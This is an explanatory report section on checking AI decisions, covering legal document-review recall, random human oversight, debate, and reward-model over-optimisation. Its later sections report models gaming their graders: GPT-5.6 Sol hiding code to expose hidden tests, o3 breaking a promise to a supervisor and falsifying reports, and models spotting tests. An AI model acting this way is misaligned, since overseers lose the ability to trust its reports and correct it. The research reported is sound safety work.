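Redgrave's study also revealed a serious gap in the usual test. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the team's own check of the documents it had set aside put its recall at 100%, while the expert's sample put it at 64%. The check did not cover relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. Those rejections also went back into the training data and trained the model to repeat the mistake. To catch such errors, someone has to sample the whole collection, including the documents that people have already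 judged.

### How disagreement limits a recall figure

The expert's sample is a better test, but it measures agreement with one person. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, the number of documents both mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one does. If two reviewers mark equally many documents and their overlap is J, then the recall of either one, measured against the other, is

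2J / (1 + J)

In earlier studies, pairs of professional reviewers had overlaps of 0.16 to 0.35, so each would have a recall of about 27% to 52% if the other's answers were treated as correct. One expert who judged the same documents at different times had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.81 with his own earlier answers, or a recall of 75% to 89%. A lawyer who demands 95% recall from a model may therefore be asking for more consistency than an expert shows when judging the same documents twice.

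A model can still get a high recall by marking more documents as relevant. Redgrave's language model marked about three times as many as the expert, and its overlap with him was 0.28, compared with 0.32 for the human team. At a stricter setting, the model's overlap was 0.42, the highest of the three, but it would have found fewer of his relevant documents.

The expert also revised some of his judgments after Redgrave showed him the language model's reasons for marking as relevant 151 documents he had rejected. He changed 10 to relevant and, by Cameron's account, moved another six to borderline. Nobody asked him to reconsider the documents he had called relevant. Cameron points out that without a second expert, no one can tell whether he was correcting mistakes or had merely been persuaded by the model's reasons. The recommendations that Deep Funding's jurors see raise the same problem.

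Errors in judging an elusion sample can affect the recall estimate more than chance in drawing the sample. In the worked example, a reviewer who wrongly marks one in 200 irrelevant documents as relevant would report about ten relevant documents among the 2,000 sampled discards, even if the original review had missed nothing. If the reviewer instead overlooks a third of the relevant documents, as Redgrave's team did by the expert's standard, finding ten implies that the sample contains 15, and recall is about 85%. The range of 82% to 95% doesn't account for either kind of error. A second reviewer can quickly recheck the ten, but checking for overlooked documents means rereading the other 1,990.

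### What courts have accepted

Judge Andrew Peck first approved model-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. He held that lawyers could use it in suitable cases with large volumes of documents if their process was reasonable, included quality control and was proportionate to the case. He also assured lawyers that they need no longer worry about being the "guinea pig" (quoted in Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, 2026). In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he treated it as settled that a party could use such methods on its own documents. Neither opinion set a minimum recall, because the law requires a reasonable search.

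Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) stated that no authority had declared language-model review reasonable. Six months later, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal judge in California let LinkedIn use Relativity's aiR tool to make the final decisions on relevance. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the tool would classify 204,444 documents, and people would check only samples from each category. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls the ruling the first federal decision to accept this use. But the plaintiffs hadn't challenged this use, so the judge did not have to decide whether the tool was accurate enough.

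The plaintiffs objected instead to the 25 search strings that LinkedIn used to narrow the files before aiR read them. The judge allowed the strings because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the strings were deficient, and told the parties to discuss them. Search terms can cause a review to miss far more relevant documents when used as a filter than when used to start active learning. As a filter, the 46-term search in the 2014 study would have limited recall to 26%, and an elusion test of the model's discards could not have detected the loss.

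The judge also refused to make LinkedIn reveal its elusion estimates, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. But the best evidence of a deficiency is often a sample of the discards, which only LinkedIn can draw, and LinkedIn has little reason to look hard for documents that might help its opponents.

Parties can avoid this by agreeing on tests in advance. A week after *Schulte*, another judge in the same district approved such an agreement in *James v. Cerebras*. It requires logs of the prompts, samples of the discarded documents at 95% confidence and an elusion rate of at most 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). The logs are useful, but the limit may be too weak. In the expert's sample from the Redgrave study, 26 of the 880 documents that the human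 team left out were relevant. That elusion rate of 2.95% is just within the limit, even though the team's review missed more than a third of the relevant documents.

In November 2026 a judge in Connecticut ordered an environmental group to disclose the prompts that its expert witness's team had used to filter documents. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that the judge considered the prompts part of the basis for the expert's opinions. That reasoning doesn't extend to the prompts a party uses to choose which of its own documents to hand over, so opponents who want those should still negotiate for them. They should also ask for a recall estimate, based on a random sample drawn before any search terms are applied and judged by someone who doesn't know which documents the model rejected. If 1% of the files are relevant, a sample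 of 5,000 would contain about 50 relevant documents, enough to estimate a recall near 90% to within roughly ten percentage points.

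## Random human review as a way to oversee an AI

Lawyers can test a document review when it ends, but an AI that keeps making decisions needs checks for as long as it runs. Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment Mehta borrows, proposed a way to provide them that takes little human work in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital. The AI acts on its own prediction of what a careful human would tell it to do. For a small random share of decisions, a human then works out a real answer, and the AI learns from it.

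A human evaluator reviews cases chosen at random. In Christiano's example, each case has a 0.001% chance of being chosen. The AI acts on its prediction either way, so nobody has to wait for the evaluator, who can spend hours on a decision the AI made in a second. One person can oversee many machines, and a committee or even a whole electorate could take the evaluator's place.

Christiano thought a good predictor might do better than a person who approves every decision in a hurry. Organisers can test this by having people deliberate at length on some recorded decisions, then checking whether the AI's predictions or a hurried person's answers came closer to the judgments reached after deliberation.

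### Why the reviews must be unpredictable

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that organisers should choose cases for review at random, after the AI has acted. If the AI can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't tell them apart from the rest, so good behaviour on the reviewed cases is evidence of good behaviour on the others.

Suppose evaluators review only the decisions made on Mondays, when most requests come from businesses. Training on these reviews corrects the AI's mistakes about businesses but not about anyone else. If the AI errs on 2% of Monday's decisions and 12% of those on other days, and every day is equally busy, the true error rate is 10.6%, but the reviews show 2%. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, because the training never covered the other days. Random reviews would show an error rate of about 10.6% and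 supply corrections from the whole week.

Deep Funding's competitors could work out which projects the jury had covered because they could resubmit against the same sample. Making a new random choice after each decision about whether to review it avoids this. Christiano expected looser precautions to be enough for most ordinary systems.

### How long an error lasts

Suppose evaluators randomly review 1% of decisions and the AI starts making a new systematic error. On average, the AI will make 100 bad decisions before evaluators have reviewed one, or 1/p for a review rate p. There is a 37% chance that they review none of the first 100, and it takes about 300 bad decisions to be 95% sure that they review at least one. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, the average is 100,000.

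One reviewed case may not be enough to correct the AI, and retraining takes time. Suppose the AI makes 50 of these errors a day, needs 20 reviewed examples to learn the correction, and goes back into use two weeks after the last of them. The expected number of bad decisions is

20 / 0.01 + 50 × 14 = 2,700

If each of these errors wastes $20, the total loss is $54,000, which a large programme could probably absorb and might partly recover. But if a single error could cause an irreversible disaster, low average losses from the others don't make the risk acceptable. Even reviewing every decision wouldn't prevent the disaster, because the AI acts before the review. Such decisions need approval in advance, or safeguards that limit what the AI can do.

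Christiano adds in *Synthesizing training data* that the evaluator must stay available and competent while the system runs, and that reviews must be frequent if the AI has to adapt quickly to new circumstances.

### The low-stakes condition

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when this kind of oversight should be enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI. Organisers then don't have to foresee every difficult case, because if the AI does badly for a while when circumstances change, retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

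The formal goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that always tries to do what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρk√T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the AI makes before it can learn from a given case, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose ρ is $20, k is 1,000 and the constant is 1. The bound on the average loss per decision is then $2 after 100 million decisions and 20 cents after 10 billion. After only a million it is $20, which is no help, since no decision can cost more than that anyway.

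Mathematicians can prove such bounds for convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Neural networks aren't convex, and Christiano gives reasons to expect them to behave similarly, but no proof. The argument also assumes that the AI can't quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources, since a decision that did either would not be small.

Its other large assumption is that someone can score each decision correctly. Christiano describes a world so full of safeguards that every big change has to happen in thousands of tiny pieces. Things could still go badly wrong if people couldn't understand the pieces. If each of 1,000 decisions removes 0.1% of something's remaining value, together they remove 63% of it. An evaluator who reviews ten of those decisions may find all ten harmless, and would probably find the other 990 harmless too. In that case, more reviews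 won't help unless the evaluator's judgment improves.

### Amplification and distillation

Iterated amplification is meant to supply that better judgment. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person splits the question into parts, such as cost, usefulness and risk, asks a copy of the current model about each, and weighs the answers. This step, called amplification, should produce slower but better judgments than the person or the model could make alone. A new model then learns to give the same final answers directly, which is called distillation. The person uses the new model as an assistant on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

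If the person asks ten subquestions each time, the first model imitates one person working alone. The second imitates a person with ten such assistants, which amounts to the work of 11 people, and the third imitates the work of 111 people. These figures assume the ideal case, in which distillation loses nothing.

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a network and finding where an item ends up after repeated shuffles. The model can find an item's position after 16 shuffles, for instance, by working out the result of eight and then applying eight more. A short program stood in for the human and split up the questions. The model learned to solve all five almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split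 a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

That greatly reduces the part of the work that people would have to do. But the program always split the questions correctly, so the experiments can't show whether people could do the same for a transit system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that experts will disagree even on some subquestions in alignment research. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true.

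Errors can also accumulate over the cycles. Suppose every question splits into two parts, both of which must be right, and distillation adds a 1% chance of error each time. The first model is right 99% of the time, and accuracy falls to 97% after one more cycle, 86% after three and 53% after five. These figures assume that nobody notices a wrong part, but a person who compares the parts may see that two answers are inconsistent and ask again. In the toy experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level of difficulty to the next.

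Fresh human checks catch some of these errors. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the assisted person examines the model whenever it changes. If she reworks 300 random questions and always agrees with the model, she can be 95% confident that it departs from her assisted judgment less than about 1% of the time. But if her assistants give her the same false bus ridership figure that the model learned from, she will agree with a wrong answer. To catch that, someone has to check the simplest parts of the question without the model's help. After five two-way splits, a question has 32 such parts, so checking one at random has a 1-in-32 chance of finding a single faulty part.

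### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

The toy experiments involved no human judgment, but for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, published the same year, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some people estimated which of two quantities was larger, such as a blue whale's weight or 50,000 kilograms. Others judged whether politicians' statements were true. Each person gave a probability within 15 or 30 seconds and could then revise it twice, with up to about four minutes in total for the estimates and eight for the statements. Ought, a research organisation that worked on the project, saw it as an early test of distillation.

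The researchers trained models to predict the slow answers, then removed most of those answers from the training data to see how much the quick ones could replace them. The table shows the average squared error of a simple regression, one of the best models.

| | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Trained with all the slow answers | 0.098 | 0.123 |
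| Trained with about 3% of the slow answers | 0.114 | 0.127 |

With 3% of the slow answers, the model kept about 60% of its advantage over a constant guess on the estimates and about 70% on the statements. For the estimates, collecting the smaller set of answers would take about a tenth as long if people used all the time they were allowed.

The advantage was small, though, and this model ignored the wording of the questions. It worked from other people's answers to the same question, so it could not make useful predictions for a question that nobody had answered. Under Christiano's proposal, nobody will have judged nearly any of the decisions beforehand. A modern language model can read the question, and Evans and colleagues expected a strong one to improve the predictions.

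They also reported that their data made a poor test. Slow answers were only a little more accurate than quick ones, so there was little deliberation for a model to learn. Claims like those Van Nostrand researched might make a better test, because quick estimates were often far from the final verdicts.

### When the evaluator cannot judge the answer

If an evaluator recognises only half of the bad decisions she reviews, the AI makes an average of 200 bad decisions before she notices one, instead of 100. If she can't recognise the error at all, she will never notice it, and her approval will teach the AI that the bad decision was right.

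*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes having two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In the example with 32 parts, a critic that knows which part is wrong can point to the faulty half at each of the five levels, leaving the judge one part to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a circuit with s components can compute the answer, the judge has to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million components. This result assumes ideal debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes.

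Debate also assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a single untrusted model can be enough when the result would hold even if a small share of the human judgments behind it were wrong. Suppose that share is 5%. If more than 5% of the judgments are wrong, checking 59 at random has at least a 95% chance of finding an error, however many judgments there are. The model must separately prove that it did the rest of the calculation correctly. Random checks are not enough when a conclusion depends on every judgment being right, much as random review fails when a single decision can be catastrophic.

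The evidence from human judges is encouraging but limited. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

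The rise within the debate group was statistically significant, but that group had started about ten points lower. Judging from the percentages, one group had 92 judges and the other had 80, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy.

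Only 28% of judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, and those judges were right 75% of the time. If organisers trained the AI only on confident verdicts, the hardest decisions would be the most likely to be left out of the training data.

Results with AI judges vary by model. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on code and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.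 An organisation could therefore attach one AI critique to each decision it samples for review, and ask evaluators for their own answer before they read the critique.

Debate can also be part of training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge worked alone and at 74.7% when a critic argued against each solution, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for longer with a critic. This matters more than the higher peak, because without correct answers nobody can tell when to stop training. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because otherwise the critic won almost every time. They haven't yet shown that the method works on questions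 without a checkable answer.

Weak-to-strong training instead tolerates the evaluator's mistakes and relies on the stronger model to learn the correct pattern despite them. *DC-W2S* (2026) describes the central finding, that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can outperform the supervisor. Suppose 20% of 10,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the correct pattern is still the most consistent one in the data, and a capable model may learn it. If the supervisor always misjudges the same kind of case, the model will probably learn that error too, because it is also a consistent pattern.

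*Trust Functions* (2026) reports a way to reduce the damage by training a filter to estimate when the weak supervisor is right and keeping only the labels it rates as likely to be right. Across general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, training on the filtered labels matched and sometimes beat training on correct answers. Researchers could measure this because they had the correct answers. Where evaluators don't have them, organisers could test a filter on questions whose answers will be known later, such as whether a study will replicate.

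## Reward models and the limits of optimising a learned judgment

Training a language model takes far more feedback than people can supply. Developers ask people to compare a limited number of outputs, then train a reward model to predict which ones they would prefer. The reward model can score any number of outputs that nobody has read, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. This tests the extrapolating model harder than most of the earlier cases did, because training constantly pushes the language model towards outputs that score well, whether or not people would like them. In Togo, few phone users had a chance to change their behaviour to influence the model's predictions.

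### Learning a score from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. A person watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, which usually took three to five seconds. A neural network, the reward model, learned from those choices to score behaviour, and the robot or program learned by trial and error to raise its score. People kept comparing clips of its latest behaviour, so the reward model kept learning too.

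The reward model is a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each item's positive score is written as eʳ, so that r can be any number. For clips with scores r₁ and r₂,

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

loss = −ln P(the choice the person made)

and training looks for the scores with the smallest total loss over all the comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a score of 2 and clip 2 a score of 1. It then predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers clip 1. The loss is 0.31 if the person does so and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. The surprising answer also pushes the two scores about 2.7 times as hard as the expected one.

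A careless answer about two clips with very different scores could therefore do a lot of damage. To limit this, the researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption caps what any single answer can add to the loss at about 3, whereas a choice that goes against a 10-point gap in scores would otherwise add 10.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour to make. They did not have to write a formula for a good backflip. In the driving game Enduro, an AI player learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or roughly one human judgment for every 3,000 frames.

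OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) applied the same approach to written instructions. A version of GPT-3 first learned to imitate answers people had written. A reward model trained on human comparisons then scored the answers this version of GPT-3 produced.

### How higher scores can mean worse answers

A reward model copies human judgment imperfectly, and optimising hard enough for its scores makes the outputs worse. This is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it using InstructGPT's setup. Paying people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled. When they optimised a language model against one of the small reward models, its score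 from the large model rose and then fell.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the starting model with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of

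ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

Writing d for its square root, they found that these curves fitted the true score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much the optimisation helps and β how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration.

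| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 2.98 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from six answers gives about three-quarters of the possible improvement, and choosing from 20,000 is hardly better than choosing from six. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The accuracy of those predictions is much better evidence for the curve than a good fit to the data they had already seen.

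Distance from the starting model can't be compared across the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further for the same improvement, partly because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

With fewer than about 2,000 human comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it. Larger reward models were also less prone to over-optimisation. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

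Later work suggests that over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too. Penalising long answers didn't fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Neither study used people to measure the true score, and the 2024 study used GPT-4's verdicts. Both studies therefore leave out the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues cite an example in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, because that satisfied the people judging it. More comparisons of the same kind would have taught the reward model to make the same mistake more reliably.

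### Why agreement on old answers is not enough

Random error in the scores explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and averaging zero. Then

expected true score = reward model's score × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true scores and N that of the noise. If the two variances are equal, only half of an apparent improvement is real. This is the same effect that flatters the winner of a contest. But under this formula a higher score still means a better answer on average, so noise of this kind can't make the true score fall.

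The fall probably comes from answers unlike the ones people compared. Suppose the compared answers are 50 to 200 words long, and the longer ones are usually better because they contain more information. A reward model that has learned to favour length will rank those answers much as people do. After optimisation, the language model may write 1,000 words where 100 would be enough, and the reward model will give the longer answer a high score. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write overlong answers in other experiments.

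A flaw can also be too rare to noticeably affect a test and still appear in most of the optimised answers. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers contain an error that the reward model scores above everything else. A test on random answers might show excellent agreement between the reward model and people. But if the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, that answer will contain the error 63% of the time, rising to 99% with 500 answers. In the earlier examples, random samples could bound the error rate because the cases they represented stayed the same, but here optimisation changes which answers people receive.

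Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons not used in training. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on such a test withstand optimisation equally well, whether the error comes from the model's size or its training data. The test therefore helps developers choose between reward models, but it doesn't show when to stop optimising. To decide that, developers need people to judge the optimised model's answers.

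### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons people had already made. They then generated ten times as many pairs as they needed and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this form of active learning worked less well than asking about random pairs.

Newer experiments have had mixed results. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that choosing informative pairs gave consistent gains across several prompt sources and training methods. But it left an interface for human annotators to future work, so the gains may not carry over to human labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that, with the same number of labels, random choice was hard to beat using a method that selects cases where the language model is uncertain and then filters them by the gap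 in reward. A modern model's own answers may already be varied and relevant enough that a random draw from them is a good training set.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that human labels are part of the difficulty. When a formula supplied perfectly consistent labels for 12 simulated control tasks, the study's active method matched or beat its rivals on most of them, though it did very badly on two. With labels from crowdworkers, none of the active methods did better than its random version. The active methods may have chosen close calls on which people disagree, as active learning can also do with moral questions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee on the number of labels needed, which adapts to the difficulty of the problem, but such guarantees depend on accurate assumptions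 about how people choose.

Organisers can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each annotator a reliability β, which multiplies the gap between the scores of the two answers being compared. If the gap is 1, someone with a β of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and someone with a β of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. By the usual statistical measure, one judgment from the more reliable person gives as much information about the gap as seven from the other. But someone who disagrees with the majority on principle also gets a low β, so a scheme that stops asking such people will become less representative even though it looks more accurate.

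Whether it is worth reducing the number of judgments depends on how much money or time each one takes. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for their Atari experiments cost about $36 and the computing about $25, so halving the number of comparisons would have saved about $18. Deep Funding's jurors typically spent 2.8 minutes on a pair of core projects. At that rate, 5,000 comparisons would take 233 hours, and halving that time would be well worth some extra computing. On the evidence so far, though, organisers can't count on active selection to save that much.

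### AI judges in place of people

Having an AI make the comparisons removes most of the labelling cost, but *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that AI-made labels and rewards can introduce systematic biases instead of purely random noise. This matters because, in the paper's mathematical model of a common training method, the outcome depends on J, the share of good answers that the judge approves minus the share of bad answers it approves. If J is positive, training favours good answers and noise mainly slows it down, but if J is negative, bad answers take over almost completely.

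J can be positive overall and negative for one kind of question. Suppose half of the answers to every question are good. On nine-tenths of the questions, an AI judge approves 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. On the remaining tenth, where bad answers tend to sound persuasive, it approves 50% of the good and 60% of the bad. The judge is right 81% of the time overall, but a model trained separately on that remaining tenth would end up giving almost nothing but bad answers. Organisers can use human checks to correct an AI judge's average score statistically, but that correction doesn't change which individual answers the judge rewards during training.

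### Models that side with the grader

Gao and colleagues studied systems that drifted towards a reward model's mistakes even though they had no information about it. They warned that their curves might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate whatever scored them. By 2026 there was evidence that models sometimes reason about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. In tests by the evaluator METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

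A model that tries to please its grader is hard to tell from one that tries to do what its developers want, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models expected the grader to reward. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. If each copy then favours the behaviour its grader is described as rewarding, the model is reward-seeking.

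They applied this to stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
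| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it had learned from any of the documents, the late version also broke its promise at close to the higher rate. The striking result is therefore the drop to 9% when the model expected the grader to reward honesty, even though the documents described its developers as wanting the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

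The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, which counts against the explanation that later versions simply absorb documents better. The evidence was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

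The method has a weakness, so the trend is more informative than any single measurement. Højmark and colleagues checked it on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of the four tests the user-pleasing model appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They think their training of that model was at fault, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

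The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports no such effect in a replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's to produce the effect. But it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models measurably more reward-seeking.

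### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A habit can spread during training without earning any reward itself, if it tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked this in small language models with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Suppose 20% of answers show some habit and earn an average reward of 0.7, while the rest earn 0.5. If each kind of answer spreads in proportion to its reward, the habit's share after one round is

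0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 26%

A habit that no answer shows can't spread, however well it would have paid.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) developed a more general framework for measuring these pressures. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a simpler toy model.

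To see why, suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. If there are ten kinds, a trick that works on only one of them has about 1,000 chances to earn reward. If there are 1,000 kinds, it has about ten. Working out the grader's criteria can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts either way, so more variety favours doing that over learning narrow tricks.

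Training on varied tasks favours both reward-seeking and sincerely trying to do what users want, because both work across tasks. Reward-seeking has the advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something users wouldn't want, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers who add more kinds of task to stop a model from relying on one narrow cue, such as length, should therefore check the new graders at least as carefully as the old ones.

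### Stopping early, combining models and asking again

The easiest remedy is to optimise less. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect on the true score as stopping early. At any given distance from the starting point, it raised the reward model's score but not the true one, though they warn that other training settings might give a different result.

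Stopping early works only if developers know when to stop. The reward model's score is a poor guide because it can keep rising after the true score has peaked. People can find the peak by comparing answers from successive versions of the model being trained. If they prefer the latest version's answer in only 45% of 400 random comparisons with an earlier version's, the true rate is probably between 40% and 50%, so training has very likely gone too far.

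Combining several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. In the noise example, where only half of an apparent improvement was real, averaging three reward models with independent noise would raise the real share to 75%. If half of the noise variance were common to all three, the real share would be only 60%. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors, including any bias toward long answers, as the Cambridge essay markers did. Gao and colleagues also suspected that real reward models' errors are substantially correlated.

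Fresh labels are the most direct way to deal with unfamiliar answers, because people compare what the new model writes. Christiano and colleagues tested training without them by collecting all their comparisons at the start. In the game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If developers split the optimisation into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the true score rises by

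βd ln k

With β = 0.1 and d = 10, going from one stage to two adds 0.69, as does going from two to four or from four to eight. The formula assumes every new reward model is as good as the first, so eight stages could need up to eight times as many labels if the old comparisons stop being useful. It also can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. Fresh labels don't remove the losses from ordinary noise, and they include any mistake the people labelling keep making.

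For most purposes, it makes sense to optimise moderately and spend the labelling budget on a few rounds of fresh comparisons, holding back some of each round for testing. Using several reward models is also worthwhile if they learn from different people or data.

These remedies are less useful against reward-seeking, because a model that predicts its judges well will also do well on new labels from them. The contrastive test can reveal reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues had to train 36 copies of each version of o3 to measure the coding preferences alone. Telling a model what its grader wants would take less compute, but they found cases where models recognised such a setup as a test and sided with the user because they expected that to score well.

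## Screening research proposals with AI and auditing the results

Some research funders also train models on people's past judgments, but use the models to sort proposals that researchers have already written. This puts less pressure on a model than training against it does, though applicants may still learn what scores well. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity based in Barcelona, uses models to flag biomedical proposals for possible rejection before expert review. The programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year, sends them to about 200 outside reviewers, and funds roughly one in twenty.

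### The "la Caixa" pilot

The foundation uses three small language models, as Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. The foundation trained them on the full text of past proposals and the scores from 1 to 8 that reviewers gave them. Each model puts a new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class. If all three choose the bottom class, two people who have served on earlier selection committees read the proposal. The proposal goes to full review with the rest if either reader has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it.

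In 2022 the foundation ran the models alongside its normal process without acting on their output. In 2023 it began removing proposals.

| | 2022 trial | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 |
| Rescued by the human checkers | 30 | 35 |
| Left out of full review | 86 (hypothetically) | 63 |
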